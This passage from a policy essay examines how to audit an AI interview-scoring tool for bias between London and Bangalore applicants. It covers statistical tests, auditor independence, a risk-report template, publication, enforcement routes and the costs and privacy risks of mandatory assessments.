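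The assessor also tries a counterfactual test, correcting the grammar in 150 Bangalore answers without changing their content. The average score hardly changes, even though the test can detect a 0.2-point penalty that the assessor planted. Finally, raters from both countries score a sample of human transcripts without knowing where the applicants live. Their scores are too inconsistent to show whether the remaining 3.5 points reflect weaker answers. Kalkar and colleagues argue that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding, and the assessor should report that here instead of declaring the scoring fair.

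### Results that require action

New York's rules set no pass mark, which *Auditing Work* describes as a basic fault. A fixed pass mark would be easy to enforce, but it could pass a harmful tool. The tool in the test case meets the four-fifths rule even though a transcription fault deprives people of interviews. Statistical significance would be a poor pass mark by itself because it depends on sample size. With about 39,000 people in each group, even rates of 50% and 49% would usually differ significantly.

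The law could also put the burden on the company to prove that any gap is smaller than a stated limit. Companies could then no longer benefit from collecting too little data. But if the true rates were equal at around 50%, a company would need about 430 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap was below 10 percentage points. For a limit of 5 points, it would need about 1,700. Samples from small minorities would rarely reach either number, so a regulator would have to accept other evidence for them.

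The best rule probably treats known faults and unexplained gaps differently. If a fault disadvantages a group, the company should repair it whatever the ratio, provided it can do so at reasonable cost. If a gap remains unexplained, the company should show that the gap is below the limit, collect more data within a fixed period, or offer applicants another route.

In the test case, the vendor switches to transcription software that makes fewer errors with Indian English, and the employer drops the question about disagreement. On the same recordings, 204 London applicants and 188 Bangalore applicants now pass, a gap of 4 points. Allowing for chance, the true gap could plausibly be almost 10 points, so the revised tool would narrowly meet a 10-point limit but not a 5-point one.

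If the raters had consistently scored the Bangalore answers higher than the model did, the vendor would have had to change the scoring instructions. If that had failed, the employer should have stopped using the tool in Bangalore, used human interviewers instead, and checked their selection rates too.

### Who does the assessment

A vendor knows its system and has the most data, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by another team under the same management, then by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The highest is review by an auditor that has an enforceable right of access and is appointed and paid by someone else. The audited company pays for most outside audits of algorithms.

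Kalkar and colleagues compare letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the rating it wanted could go to another agency. They propose that companies instead pay fees into a fund whose administrator chooses and pays the evaluator, an idea based partly on the US body that oversees company auditors. This would remove the evaluator's incentive to please the company, but Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI and might gain from a larger market. A fund covering thousands of employers would be harder to run than one covering only vendors, so a government could start with vendors.

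A legal requirement could restrict auditors' conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a California law requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars this only during the audit, so an auditor could audit a company while hoping to be hired a month later, though a general ban on conflicting interests might still apply.

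An auditor can be financially independent and still share the vendor's blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that this is likely when both rely on the same AI model. An assessor who asked the vendor's own language model whether the Bangalore answers deserved higher scores would probably get the same bias. A London firm assessing this tool would also need transcribers and raters in Bangalore who know the local accents. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people from the Global South are underrepresented among evaluators.

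In the test case, the vendor could sensibly run the twelve-group test and the employer could run the trial. A regulator would assign an auditor to approve the plan and recheck a random sample of recordings.

### Bogucka and colleagues' report template

Assessors would also need a standard form, and the template by Bogucka and colleagues is a possible starting point. The researchers interviewed two compliance experts and collected requirements from the EU AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US agency NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. They then worked through five versions in half-hour sessions with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. Participants found the early description of a system's use unclear, for example, so the researchers divided it into purpose, capability, domain, user and the people affected.

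The final template has five sections:

- the system's use, components, data, evaluation and teams;
- risks, each with a likelihood and a level;
- measures to reduce the risks;
- benefits;
- governance, including how to report a problem and who is responsible.

A separate list of 32 statements helps staff gather the information.

To test the template, the researchers completed it for a "meeting companion", an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings. Eight practitioners at the same company and five compliance experts compared the result with a report in a more conventional format. They rated the new report as more complete and broader, and found both reports easy to use. The new report's lowest rating for completeness was for the EU AI Act.

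This is useful evidence about presentation, but the two reports contained much of the same material, and participants judged only the documents. The study didn't test whether completing the template helps a company find harms it would otherwise miss, or makes the company more likely to act.

The template has no section on culture or language. The closest entries cover the geographic extent of use, the groups affected and the diversity of the teams. The employer could enter "UK and India" and complete every section without comparing any scores. Bogucka and colleagues designed the template so that users could add sections, so a regulator could add fields for interview languages, the reasons for choosing each group, the number of people tested, and the smallest gap that each test could have detected.

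With those fields, the employer's report would include these entries:

- The assessment covers one version of the tool, used in English for named jobs in London and Bangalore.
- The original version passed 50% of London applicants and 40% of Bangalore applicants, with 400 people in each city.
- Transcription errors and one question accounted for most of the gap. The vendor has changed the transcription software and the employer has removed the question.
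- A 4-point gap remains. The evidence is insufficient to show whether it reflects the answers or the scoring, and the true gap could be almost 10 points.
- The trial was too small to compare language groups within Bangalore. The vendor's mock interviews provide separate results for them.
- The employer will repeat the comparison with the next 400 applicants in each city. Until then, any rejected applicant can ask a person to review the recording.

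### Publication

New York's experience shows that a duty to publish audits achieves little without a common place and format. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers could save it. A public register with permanent copies would make audits easy to find and preserve old ones, at little cost.

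Vendors will object to publishing everything, partly because applicants could learn how to get a higher score. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full findings to the company and the oversight body, findings about the tool's actual use to the employer, and a structured summary to the public. The summary should include the number of people and the selection rate in each group so that outsiders can check the conclusion, unless a group is so small that these figures could identify someone.

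Publicly naming companies may also encourage them to fix errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a published audit that named companies for errors in their face-analysis software. A year later, the software made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. This evidence comes from only a few companies, whose product outsiders could easily retest.

### Enforcement and legal routes

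Enforcers need to know which companies are using covered tools. Waiting for complaints has worked badly in New York, so a law should require companies to register these tools before using them. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body examine a random selection of evaluations, as well as high-stakes cases and those that attract credible complaints. Random checks matter most here because an applicant rarely knows that software has recognized her speech incorrectly.

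The test case also crosses a border. A UK regulator could act against the employer in London, but an applicant in Bangalore would benefit only if the law covered recruitment abroad. A simple solution is to make the vendor responsible for testing the tool for every population it is sold for. India could also build on an existing duty. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, its data protection rules require "significant" data fiduciaries, a class of organisations with extra duties, to commission a data-protection impact assessment and audit every year.

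Governments can introduce these requirements in several ways.

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Binds companies that would rather not test | Slow to amend, and a later legislature can repeal it, as Colorado's did |
| Harmonised standard | Can specify sample sizes and methods in detail, and gives companies a reason to follow them | Depends on a statute for its force, and may leave the choice of groups to the provider |
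| Public procurement | A government can demand test results before it signs a contract | Doesn't bind vendors that sell only to private employers |
| Voluntary certification | Quick to start and able to try out methods | Vendors with the worst tools have little reason to apply |

Recent US laws show the limits of certification. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney announced a California framework for independent assessments of AI safety. Kalkar and colleagues explain that evaluators can earn a state designation under this law, SB 813, but that no company has to hire one. Connecticut's pilot scheme offers a stronger incentive, because companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. That evidence could also protect a company whose certificate covered the wrong risks.

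Procurement looks like the best place to begin, since a public employer can require the transcription test in its next contract and learn what it costs. A statute could then require private employers to use the tests that work, and leave the technical detail to a standard.

### The case against a mandate

Cost is the most obvious objection. Suppose the vendor pays 4,620 volunteers £20 each for a ten-minute mock interview, then pays transcribers £20 an hour, with each hour of speech taking four hours to transcribe. The volunteers would cost about £92,000 and the transcription about £62,000. A vendor with 100 clients could recover this by charging each one about £1,500, but a vendor with five clients would have to charge each about £31,000. A mandate could therefore push small vendors out of the market. Government would have costs too. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*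 (2025) reports a state agency's estimate that an earlier version of California's auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

Much of the vendors' cost comes from each one collecting the same kinds of recordings. A public body could pay for one set and let every vendor test on it, keeping some recordings secret so that nobody could train a system to pass. Employers would still have to run their own trials. An expensive rule might drive some employers back to human recruiters, whose biases nobody measures. That is a good reason to monitor selection rates whatever method an employer uses.

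Critics also expect companies to treat the assessment as a formality. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined 12 online tools that help companies understand their duties, and found that the tools often oversimplified the law and could give false confidence. Six participants in Bogucka and colleagues' study wanted software to help fill in the template, and the researchers warn that staff may understate problems out of fear. This is a strong argument against a duty that a company can meet with written answers alone, but a weaker one against a duty to report the number of people tested and the results by group, since an auditor can recalculate those figures.

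A mandate could also create demand for audits before there are enough competent auditors. People interviewed for *Auditing Work* disagreed about what makes an auditor legitimate and had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that auditors are often unsure which measure of fairness suits the case. The EU already requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms, but *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that researchers have hardly studied how those auditors test algorithms in practice. A legislature could make each test compulsory only once its method is reliable. It could require transcript comparisons now, because two competent auditors should get similar results, but requiring a verdict on whether the scoring is culturally fair would be premature.

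The hardest objection is that comparing results by first language, religion or caste requires collecting information that an employer could misuse, and that official categories can make divisions between groups seem more fixed than they are.

Technical safeguards can reduce the danger of misuse. Zaccour and colleagues tested differential privacy, which adds random noise to published totals to hide whether a particular person is in the data. With 1,000 people, comparisons were still reliable at a moderate level of protection. Noise at that level typically changes each count by about two people, which hardly matters in a group of 400 but could reverse the result in a group of 17. Totals can also be enough for legal action. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits using only tables of past decisions, and its analysis later served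 as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

Some people object to being classified by traits such as caste, religion or first language, whatever the safeguards. For them, the law should allow tests that don't need these labels, such as comparing human and automatic transcripts of what each applicant said. That comparison would show if the automatic transcript had left a "no" out of an applicant's answer.
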